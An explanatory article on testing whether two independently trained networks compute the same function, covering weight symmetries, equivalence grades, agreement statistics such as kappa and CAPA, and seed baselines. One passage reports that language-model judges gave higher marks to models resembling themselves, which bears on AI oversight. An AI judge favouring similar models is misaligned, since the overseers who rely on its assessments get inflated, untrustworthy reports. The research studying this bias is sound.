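# Testing Whether Two Independently Trained Neural Networks Compute the Same Function

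## What it means for two trained networks to compute the same function

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list. In a classifier, the returned list holds one score per class (cat, dog, lorry), and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. These raw scores are called logits, and a last step called softmax usually turns them into probabilities that add up to one. A network is therefore a function in the mathematical sense. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) write it as $f: I \to O$, where $I$ is the set of allowed inputs and $O$ the set of possible outputs. Two networks $f$ and $g$ compute the same function if $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ in $I$.

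Separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, and most purposes don't require it. Someone who asks whether two networks are "the same" usually means one of several weaker conditions.

### Training runs and seeds

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, a very common activation function, keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A training run starts with random weights and feeds the network small batches of examples. After each batch, it measures how wrong the answers are and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The architecture, the data, the optimiser (the rule for shifting the weights) and the settings make up the *training recipe*, which is everything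 about a run except its random choices.

Those random choices come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, the *seed*. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists what the seed controls in a neural network: the initial weights, the shuffling of the data before each pass, and dropout, which sets some outputs to zero at random during training. Image classifiers are often also trained on random crops and flips of the pictures. In principle, the same recipe with the same seed gives the same network, but in practice the hardware can prevent this. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs on a CPU agreed on every prediction, while runs on other hardware still disagreed after the experimenters had removed all the randomness they could. Some fast low-level routines give slightly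 different results each time, whatever the seed.

Two runs of one recipe with different seeds don't end near the same weights, even though both reduce the same error on the same data. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier twice with identical random choices, but in the second run they changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest step that 32-bit arithmetic allows. The two accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by 10.42 after three. Both runs finished at about 90% accuracy, with very different weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, while the same change made later does not.

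It hardly matters which random choice differs between two training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of language models that differed only in their initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.0076, compared with 0.0082 for models that also differed in data order.

### Why comparing the weights does not settle it

Different weights would be good evidence of different functions if each function had only one set of weights. A small network that Eleftheriadis and colleagues use as an illustration is enough to show that this is false. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs:

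$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2 + 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1)$$

$$y_1 = 2h_1 - h_2 + 2, \qquad y_2 = -h_1 - 2h_2 + 2$$

For the input (0, 1) the hidden neurons give 2 and 3, and the outputs are 3 and −6.

If the two hidden neurons swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the incoming weights in the first position change from (−2, 1) to (1, 2). The networks therefore differ when compared position by position, but the outputs are still 3 and −6 because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

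Rescaling the first neuron, with the order left alone, also preserves the function. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 gives weights of −20 and 10 and a bias of 10. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so the neuron now gives 20 instead of 2. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10, to 0.2 and −0.1, keeps its contributions to the outputs at 4 and −2. Its contributions also stay the same for every other input.

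In general, for a neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $a$, the replacement

$$(w, b, a) \mapsto (\alpha w, \alpha b, a/\alpha), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, and so does any reordering of the neurons within a layer. A layer of 100 neurons has more than $10^{157}$ orderings, and each neuron has its own free choice of $\alpha$. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey many such *weight symmetries*, meaning changes to the weights that leave the output the same on all inputs. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have larger ones. Their attention layers use two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, only through a product, so any invertible matrix can go into one as long as its inverse goes into the other.

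One could match up the neurons and rescale them to undo the symmetries, then compare the weights. A close match would be evidence that the networks compute the same function, but a poor match would show very little. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that a ReLU network can contain dead neurons, which never contribute to the output. The incoming weights of these neurons can therefore differ between two networks without affecting the output, and no reordering or rescaling will make them match. If the networks have different architectures, it may not even be possible to match their neurons. The networks therefore have to be compared by the outputs they produce for the same inputs.

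### Grades of sameness

The table lists five conditions. The first three are standard in work on equivalence checking. Jagielski and colleagues call the agreement in the fourth row *fidelity* and contrast it with accuracy.

| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x \in I$ | The small network above and its copy with the neurons swapped |
| Epsilon equivalence | $\lVert f(x) - g(x) \rVert < \varepsilon$ for every $x \in I$ | Probabilities of (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15): the largest gap is 0.1, which passes at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ |
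| Top-label equivalence | $\arg\max f(x) = \arg\max g(x)$ for every $x \in I$ | The same two lists: both put the second class first |
| Distributional equivalence | $\Pr_{x \sim D}[\arg\max f(x) = \arg\max g(x)] \geq 1 - \delta$ | The same label on 97% of photographs drawn from $D$, with $\delta = 0.03$ |
| Equal accuracy | $\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}[\arg\max f(x) = y] = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}[\arg\max g(x) = y]$ | Both right on 90% of photographs, perhaps not the same 90% |

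Here $\arg\max$ gives the class with the highest score, $D$ is a stated distribution of inputs, and $y$ is the correct label. The double bars denote a distance between two lists of scores, such as the largest difference for any one class.

Exact equivalence implies all the others, but epsilon and top-label equivalence do not imply each other. Suppose the distance between two outputs is the largest difference between their corresponding scores. The probabilities (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are 0.02 apart but give different labels. The probabilities (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01) give the same label but are 0.48 apart. Epsilon equivalence guarantees the same label wherever one network's top score exceeds its second-highest by at least $2\varepsilon$, because the other network's score for the top label is less than $\varepsilon$ lower and its score for any other label is less than $\varepsilon$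 higher.

Top-label equivalent networks agree on every allowed input, so they have equal accuracy on any distribution of those inputs. If two networks agree on a fraction $1 - \delta$ of a distribution, their accuracies on it differ by at most $\delta$. Equal accuracy, however, implies little about agreement. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may agree on every input, or may disagree on as many as 20% of inputs if their mistakes never overlap. The image classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained from different seeds disagreed on 10.7% of inputs, about midway between these extremes.

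Epsilon equivalence depends on which outputs one compares. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two networks can have very different logits and identical softmax outputs. Epsilon equivalence is also not transitive. If $f$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ and $g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a third network, $f$ and the third may be almost $2\varepsilon$ apart, so a long series of equivalent replacements can end with a network far from the original.

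The set of inputs matters as much as the formula. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls agreement on every possible image highly unlikely in practice and suggests specifying a narrower set, such as images that resemble a given collection. Jagielski and colleagues show that testing two networks for exact equivalence is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Agreement on a distribution is easy to estimate, but the estimate applies only to that distribution. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn that a high score may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to reveal differences.

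How closely two networks must match depends on the purpose. Jagielski and colleagues study attackers who copy a model by querying it. An attacker who wants a working product needs only an accurate copy, but one who wants to test attacks on the copy before using them against the original needs a copy that also reproduces the original's mistakes.

### Accuracy, function and internal computation

People often confuse three claims: that two networks are equally accurate, that they compute the same function, and that they compute it in the same way. Networks can become more accurate during training while the functions they compute become less alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracked language models of several sizes, each trained from several seeds. Between roughly steps 256 and 2,000, every model got better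 at predicting text, while models from different seeds moved further apart in the probabilities they gave to the next word.

A toy task from Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, shows how two networks can compute the same function in different ways. The network must decide whether a list of $n$ numbers contains each of 1 to $n$ exactly once. One procedure sorts the list and checks that it reads 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another looks for duplicates. Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand for six procedures of these two kinds. If a sorting network and a duplicate-finding network never made an error, they would compute exactly the same function, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other. Matching outputs therefore don't show that two networks carry out the same computation, although networks that do carry out the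 same computation from input to output will have matching outputs.

### Two networks or two recipes

Comparing two trained networks can show that those two agree, but it cannot establish that their training procedures give the same function, because that claim covers every network the procedures might produce. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) make this distinction between an *artifact* and the *procedure* that produces it. Much of the earlier research on the language model BERT relied on a single released copy, so they trained 25 more with different initial weights and data order. The original scored within the range of the 25 on most tasks, but above all of them on one task and below all of them on another. Slight differences in the training setup may explain part of these gaps.

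A recipe therefore corresponds to a distribution over functions, with each seed giving one draw. Two networks may happen to agree closely even though their recipes generally give different results. Two recipes may also be interchangeable even though no two networks from either agree on every input. Suppose two networks from the same recipe with different seeds (a *seed pair*) typically disagree on 10% of inputs. If two networks from different recipes (a *cross pair*) also disagree on 10%, then by this measure changing the recipe made no more difference than changing the seed. The spread of scores over seed pairs is the *seed baseline*. Measuring it for large models takes a lot of compute because every seed requires another full training run, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) acknowledges that most released models come without alternative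 seeds.

### Why people ask

Some researchers want to study a simpler network in place of a complicated one. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, could see little structure in the weights of an ordinary small transformer, so they trained a constrained version whose weights were regular enough to read an algorithm from. That algorithm is informative about the ordinary transformer only if the two behave alike. Sun and Toneva similarly hope to save effort by interpreting a language model with 160 million parameters instead of a related one with 2.8 billion. Equal accuracy is not enough to justify either substitution, and even equal outputs would not show that the two networks use the same mechanism.

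Others want to know whether a finding would survive retraining. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model trained on data about a disease in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit in the model (a small group of components that does an identifiable job). If the circuit is absent after retraining with the same recipe and a new seed, it is a poor guide to the biology. Because the question is about the recipe, researchers need at least a second network trained with it to begin answering.

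Similarity is a problem when one model checks another's work or several models vote, because both methods rely on the models failing on different inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, more so when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. In a test on Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote is weaker evidence of correlated errors than the 87% figure, because a vote that includes poor models can score below the best model even when errors are independent. Shared errors show that the models are not independent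 checks on those questions, but they don't prove that the models compute the same function, since quite different models can choose the same plausible wrong option.

A full test compares the two networks' outputs, input gradients (how fast the output changes with each input coordinate), feature attributions (how much each input feature contributed to the output), and the influence of individual training examples. It compares each score with the seed baseline and with the score from the same comparison on deliberately mismatched inputs. It also searches for inputs on which the two networks differ.

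## Measuring how often the outputs agree

The easiest way to compare two networks is to run both on the same inputs and compare their outputs. How much this shows depends on how much of the output one can get. A commercial service may return only the chosen label, while someone with the weights can read every probability and gradient. Klabunde and colleagues sort existing measures of functional similarity into five families, which differ in the access they need.

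| Family | What it compares | Access to the networks | Correct labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | One score per network, such as accuracy | Outputs | Yes |
| Hard predictions | The predicted labels | Outputs | Only to correct for error rates |
| Soft predictions | The probabilities or scores of all classes | Outputs, including the scores | No |
| Gradients and adversarial examples | How the outputs respond when the inputs change | Usually the weights | For some measures |
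| Stitching | A hybrid with the early layers of one network and the late layers of the other | The weights | Usually |

One example is enough to compare most of the measures that need only outputs. Take two image classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and a test set of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of ten classes. Each network gets 95% right. On 96% of the photographs they are right together or wrong together. These figures fix all four counts:

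| | $g$ right | $g$ wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ right | 9,300 | 200 |
| $f$ wrong | 200 | 300 |

Each network makes 500 errors, so each must be wrong on 200 of the 400 photographs that only one of them gets right. Each network's other 300 errors are on photographs that both get wrong.

### Disagreement rate

The disagreement rate is the share of inputs that get different labels from the two networks. People who maintain deployed models call it churn. For $N$ inputs,

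$$d(f,g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_f(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_g(x_i)\right],$$

where $\hat{y}_f(x)$ is the label $f$ predicts and the bracket counts 1 when the labels differ and 0 otherwise. The calculation needs the predicted labels and nothing else, so it also works on inputs whose correct labels nobody knows.

The four counts in the example only narrow the disagreement rate to between 4% and 7%, because they show whether each network was right but not which label it chose. The networks must disagree on the 400 photographs that only one of them labels correctly. They may also disagree on any number of the 300 that both get wrong, because their wrong labels may differ.

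Accuracy alone already limits the rate. If two labels differ, at most one of them is correct, so at least one network has made an error. With error rates $e_f$ and $e_g$,

$$d(f,g) \leq \Pr[f \text{ wrong or } g \text{ wrong}] \leq e_f + e_g.$$

The last step is an inequality because the sum counts twice the inputs that both networks get wrong. The disagreement rate is also at least $|e_f - e_g|$, because the two networks' accuracies cannot differ by more than that rate. For the worked pair, the disagreement rate is between 0% and 10%.

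This all but guarantees a low disagreement rate between accurate networks. Two networks with 1% error each cannot disagree on more than 2% of inputs, whatever they have learned. For two networks with 30% error each, a rate of 2% would be remarkably low. Klabunde and colleagues describe a version that rescales the rate so that 0 is the lowest value the two networks' error rates allow and 1 is the highest. The pair in the worked example then scores between 0.4 and 0.7. The rescaled rate is an improvement, but it still doesn't account for how much two unrelated networks would agree by chance.

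### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. It uses only whether each answer was right, and it subtracts the agreement that the two accuracies would produce if the errors were independent. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of inputs on which the networks are right together or wrong together, and let $p_f$ and $p_g$ be their accuracies. Then

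$$c_{exp} = p_f p_g + (1-p_f)(1-p_g), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}.$$

The second formula is Cohen's kappa, an old statistic from the social sciences for agreement between two human raters. It gives 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance and negative values for anything lower. For the worked pair,

$$c_{exp} = 0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.58.$$

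The 96% agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two networks with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 90% of the photographs. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 90.5%. Only the range from 90.5% to 100% is informative, and 96% is a little over halfway along it. $g$ is right on 200 of the 500 photographs that $f$ gets wrong. Still, both networks are wrong on 300 photographs, far more than the 25 expected if their errors were independent.

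*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that for two classifiers of equal accuracy, kappa is the share of copied responses. With a kappa of 0.58, the pair in the worked example behaves as if $g$ copied $f$'s result, right or wrong, on 58% of the photographs and was right on 95% of the rest, independently of $f$.

Comparisons with the same raw agreement can have very different kappas. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared which queries a language model could handle by itself before and after a further round of training. The two sets of yes-or-no labels matched on 95.5% of queries on average, about the same as in the worked example, but the mean kappa was 0.895. Chance agreement, calculated from those two averages, was only about 57%, which left far more room for the labels to differ than in the worked example.

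A kappa can compare either predicted labels or errors, so a reader also has to check which one is reported. Klabunde and colleagues give the version for predicted labels, which calculates chance agreement from how often each network uses each class. With ten equally common classes, chance agreement is about 10%. If the two networks in the worked example disagree on 5% of the photographs, the kappa of their labels is (0.95 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 0.94, while the kappa of their errors is still 0.58. Both values are correct, but the 0.94 mostly reflects that two good classifiers recognise the same objects.

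Error consistency requires correct labels, and it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also stops working near perfect accuracy. Klein and colleagues show that if one network makes no errors, kappa is 0 whatever the other one does. A difference in accuracy also limits kappa. If $f$ is 95% accurate and $g$ is 85% accurate, kappa cannot exceed 0.46, even when $g$ repeats all of $f$'s errors. Error consistency is therefore easiest to interpret when the accuracies are close.

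### Shared biases and shared difficulty

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to sixteen convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, and to human observers. The test images were silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three sets, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the mixed pictures. These results suggested that convolutional networks all classify images in much the same way.

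Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) dispute this in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. Their argument uses signal detection theory, which describes a choice between two classes in terms of an internal quantity, called the decision variable, and a threshold. A network answers "cat" when the variable is above the threshold and "dog" when it is below. Two networks can make the same errors because their decision variables rise and fall together from image to image, or because both thresholds are too high and both networks answer "dog" too often, and kappa does not separate these two causes.

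Their alternative, decision variable correlation, does not use the threshold. For each pair of classes, they fit a linear classifier to each network's internal activations and use it to place every image on a scale between the two classes. They then correlate the positions that two networks give to images of the same class. The procedure needs access to activations, so it compares representations more than outputs.

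Qian and colleagues then looked for a shared bias in the 2020 comparison and found one in a step that the experimenters had added. The networks had been trained on 1,000 fine-grained classes, and Geirhos and colleagues averaged the probabilities within groups to get 16 broad ones. With unusual images such as line drawings, this averaging made the networks strongly prefer some categories. When Qian and colleagues replaced it with a fitted classifier, the kappas between networks largely agreed with the decision variable correlations. On a separate set of 3,200 images, the average kappa between networks was 0.23, and the kappa between two monkeys, with choices decoded from recordings of their neurons, was 0.22. In a simulation, shifting both thresholds in the same direction strongly affected kappa but did not change decision variable correlation.

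How much of the worked pair's 0.58 could come from a bias of this kind? Suppose both networks are reluctant to answer "lorry". They get the 9,000 photographs of other classes right and recognise only half of the 1,000 lorries, with independent chance deciding which half. Each is again 95% accurate. Both are wrong on 250 lorries and both are right on 9,250 photographs, so they match on 95%, and kappa is

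$$\frac{0.95 - 0.905}{0.095} \approx 0.47.$$

That is about four-fifths of the original value, even though the two networks have no tendency to miss the same lorries. Computing kappa separately for each correct class checks for this effect. Among the lorries alone, both networks are 50% accurate and match half the time, so kappa is 0. If the worked pair's kappa stayed at 0.58 when computed this way, a preference for or against whole classes could not explain it.

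The objection is right about kappa, but whether it matters for a test of sameness depends on where the bias comes from. If both networks learned to avoid "lorry", the avoidance is part of the functions they compute and should count as similarity, though much weaker similarity than failing on the same photographs. A bias that the experimenters introduce while processing the outputs belongs to neither network. Multiple-choice tests have a related problem with the position of the options. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 language models, apart from overall skill, followed the letter of the correct answer.

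Differences in difficulty raise kappa in a similar way. The formula for $c_{exp}$ treats every input as equally likely to go wrong, but nearly every network does worse on some inputs, such as blurred photographs or obscure questions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which all 32 language models contradicted the human answer on 38, 8 and 4 items in three tests of reasoning about short texts. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item per test. The paper rejects independence but points out that differences in difficulty could cause the same clustering. We should therefore expect a kappa above 0 from almost any two competent networks. The kappa of networks that differ only in their seed is a more demanding standard.

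### Agreement on the same wrong answer

There is usually one way to be right and several ways to be wrong, so a shared wrong answer is more telling than a shared right one. The simplest measure looks only at the inputs that both networks get wrong:

$$w = \Pr\left[\hat{y}_f(x) = \hat{y}_g(x) \mid f \text{ and } g \text{ both wrong}\right].$$

Calculating $w$ requires the predicted labels and the correct ones. In the worked example, the disagreement rate is $d = 4\% + 3\% \times (1-w)$, so it ranges from 4% to 7% depending on $w$. If the networks picked among the nine wrong classes at random, $w$ would be 1/9 and they would disagree on 6.7% of the photographs. With $w = 0.6$, they would disagree on 5.2%.

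The value 0.6 is typical of one large collection of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used the stored answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice would give $w = 1/3$, but the average over pairs of models was 0.60. On a second leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. The average was 0.423, compared with 0.127 for random choice, and every pair was above the random level.

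A regression on the Hugging Face data linked a shared developer to an increase of 0.066 in $w$ and a shared base architecture to an increase of 0.076. More accurate models agreed more on their errors even with both factors controlled for. High accuracy does not automatically raise $w$, because $w$ counts only questions that both models get wrong. However, the questions that two strong models both miss are a different and probably harder set, and they may have more tempting wrong options.

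Two pairs in the Helm data show how $w$ can help identify a common origin. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which adds image input to the other's language model, had $w = 0.97$. A Google model and a model from the company Writer had $w = 0.9987$, on about 22% of all the questions, and the researchers knew of no public statement connecting them. Agreement that close over some 3,000 errors is hard to explain unless the two share a model or much of their training, but it doesn't show which of these they share.

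Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, however, because test writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and two different models can choose the same one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline, which shuffles the answers but preserves how often each model chooses each wrong option. The test had only 46 questions, all on difficult science. In one comparison between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, both were wrong on only 12 questions, and the result was not statistically significant.

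Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options on a larger scale. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, collecting five answers from each model to each question. For every pair, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. They estimated the level expected by chance from how often the other 36 models' answers matched when they got the same questions wrong, and applied the same correction as in kappa. The corrected score averaged about 0.14, both for the pairs whose free-text answers were most similar in meaning and for the pairs whose answers were least similar. Language models therefore share wrong answers more often than tempting options explain, but the excess is much smaller than a comparison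 of 0.60 with 1/3 suggests.

The corrected score is not on the same scale as error consistency. If the worked pair have $w = 0.6$, they share 180 wrong answers among the 700 photographs that at least one of them gets wrong. If other networks also give the same wrong label on 60% of their joint errors, the expected share is about 0.015 and the corrected score is about 0.25, while the pair's error consistency is 0.58. The whole excess over the expected share then comes from failing on the same photographs, because the pair choose the same wrong label on joint errors no more often than other networks do. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their score combines the two effects.

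For numerical answers, one can correlate the models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did this for Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors of different models on the same question had a correlation of 0.591, compared with 0.906 for two answers from the same model. With a correlation of 0.591, averaging 30 answers from different models reduces error only as much as averaging 1.65 independent answers. In the leaderboard data, models from the same family were more alike than others, but here they were not detectably so.

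Mistakes in the answer key can also produce shared "errors", since two good models will both give the right answer where the key is wrong. An audit for the Fermi study flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong, and removing them made little difference. But in the worked example, 100 mislabelled photographs that both networks classified correctly would make up a third of the 300 joint errors. Anyone who finds a high $w$ should check a sample of the joint errors before drawing conclusions from it.

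### Distances between predicted probabilities

Labels discard everything about a network's output except which class came first. If the probabilities are available, a common way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities $p$ from one network and $q$ from the other, on a single input,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

It is 0 when the two lists are identical. It is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a class that $p$ considers possible. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each list with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

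$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to about 0.693 with natural logarithms, and researchers usually report its average over the test inputs. Neither it nor the Kullback–Leibler divergence uses correct labels.

Probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) give different labels, but their Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.0002. The divergence between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.99, 0.01), which give the same label, is 0.19, over 900 times as large. The KL divergence of this second pair is 1.57 in one direction and 0.62 in the other, so reports of KL divergence have to state the direction.

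Averages of these distances can mislead. An average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.001 over 10,000 photographs could come from tiny differences everywhere, or from about 14 photographs on which the networks are certain of different classes, with identical outputs on the rest. The largest values and upper percentiles distinguish these cases. High accuracy can also lower the average, because two networks that are confident and usually right will have similar probabilities on most inputs. If one network is more confident than the other, the divergence will be large even where every label matches. Klabunde and colleagues describe a compromise called surrogate churn, which divides each network's list of probabilities by its largest entry, raises the results to a power $\alpha$ and takes half the total difference. As $\alpha$ grows, surrogate churn approaches the ordinary disagreement rate.

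Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure that uses probabilities, separates different wrong answers and corrects for accuracy. Their Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) keeps the form of kappa and changes its two ingredients. The observed agreement is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities:

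$$c^p_{obs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_f(o \mid x)\, p_g(o \mid x),$$

where $o$ runs over the answer options of question $x$. For the expected agreement, let $\bar{p}_f$ be the average probability that $f$ gives to the correct option, and $K_x$ the number of options. Then

$$c^p_{exp} = \bar{p}_f\,\bar{p}_g + (1-\bar{p}_f)(1-\bar{p}_g)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{K_x - 1}, \qquad \kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{obs} - c^p_{exp}}{1 - c^p_{exp}}.$$

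The second term uses the same generous baseline as before, assuming that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA requires the models' output probabilities and the correct answers. If only labels are available, one can assign probability 1 to the chosen option. The two models in the worked example then score between 0.28, if they never choose the same wrong label, and 0.59, if they always do when both are wrong. Their error consistency is 0.58 throughout this range.

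Two identical networks generally score below 1 on CAPA. If a network gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question and is compared with an exact copy, the observed agreement is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A score of 1 requires both networks to put all their probability on the same option every time. CAPA works well as a measure of overlapping mistakes, but a divergence is better for testing whether two sets of probabilities are equal. Anyone using CAPA can compute each network's score against itself for reference.

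Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether better language models make more similar mistakes. They took 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, along with their answers to two sets of hard questions, and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared only models from different developers, so that models derived from one another would not distort the result. Average CAPA rose clearly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason for the rise.

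In a further test, nine language models marked other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them by CAPA, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, since strong models resemble strong judges. Controlling for the marked model's accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on the multiple-choice version was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

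### Sampling error

All of these scores are estimates from a finite set of inputs. The uncertainty in the disagreement rate is small and easy to calculate. A rate of 5% measured on 10,000 inputs has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 5.4%.

Kappa is less stable, because it depends heavily on the few inputs that the networks get wrong. Klein and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap to find its confidence interval. Each round draws 10,000 inputs at random from the 10,000 tested, allowing repeats, and recomputes kappa from both networks' results on those inputs. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. For the worked pair, it is about 0.54 to 0.62. With 1,000 photographs and the same proportions, it would be about 0.46 to 0.70.

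Many published comparisons used fewer inputs than that. Klein and colleagues computed intervals for 52 vision models that earlier researchers had ranked by their error consistency with people, and every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain, any of the top ten could have been second. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 inputs and aiming for an accuracy of about 75%, and never more than 90%. Both networks in the worked example are above that limit, so a harder set of photographs would better test whether their errors coincide.

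When a study compares many networks, the pairs are not independent observations, because each network belongs to more than one pair. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, which form 703 pairs, with each model in 37 of them. They resampled whole models instead of pairs, which gives confidence intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

Perfect agreement on a sample also has a margin of error. Suppose two networks give the same label on all 10,000 inputs. If their true disagreement rate is $d$ and the inputs are independent draws, the probability of seeing no disagreement is $(1-d)^{10{,}000}$. This stays above 5% until $d$ reaches about 0.0003, so the test rules out only rates above about 0.03% at the usual 95% confidence. For $N$ inputs with no disagreements, the limit is about $3/N$, so lowering it to one in a million would require agreement on about three million inputs.

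## Using networks that differ only in random seed as the yardstick

If two image classifiers disagree on 15% of photographs, the disagreement may be no larger than a change of random seed would cause, or it may be much larger. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* measured how much disagreement the seed causes on five image collections, using ten runs per recipe that differed only in their random choices.

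| Image collection | Error rate | Disagreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| SVHN (digits from house numbers) | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 39.0% | 27.0% |

A cross pair with 15% disagreement would disagree about as often as a seed pair on ImageNet, but more than twice as often as one on CIFAR-10. Every other similarity score needs the same comparison with seed pairs, because the seed also changes input gradients, feature attributions and training-example influence.

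### What to vary and what to hold fixed

A seed pair should differ in everything the recipe leaves to chance: initial weights, data order, any random crops and flips, and variation from the hardware. If the experimenter fixes any of these, seed pairs will be too similar, and a harmless change to the recipe will look large by comparison.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* separated these sources by training a classifier on CIFAR-10 five times under each condition. On a CPU, varying only the initial weights gave 7.9% disagreement, varying only the data order gave 5.7%, and varying both gave 8.0%, well below the sum of the two. On a GPU, runs with the same initial weights and data order still disagreed on 3.7% of the images, because tiny hardware differences had made their weights diverge within 100 training steps.

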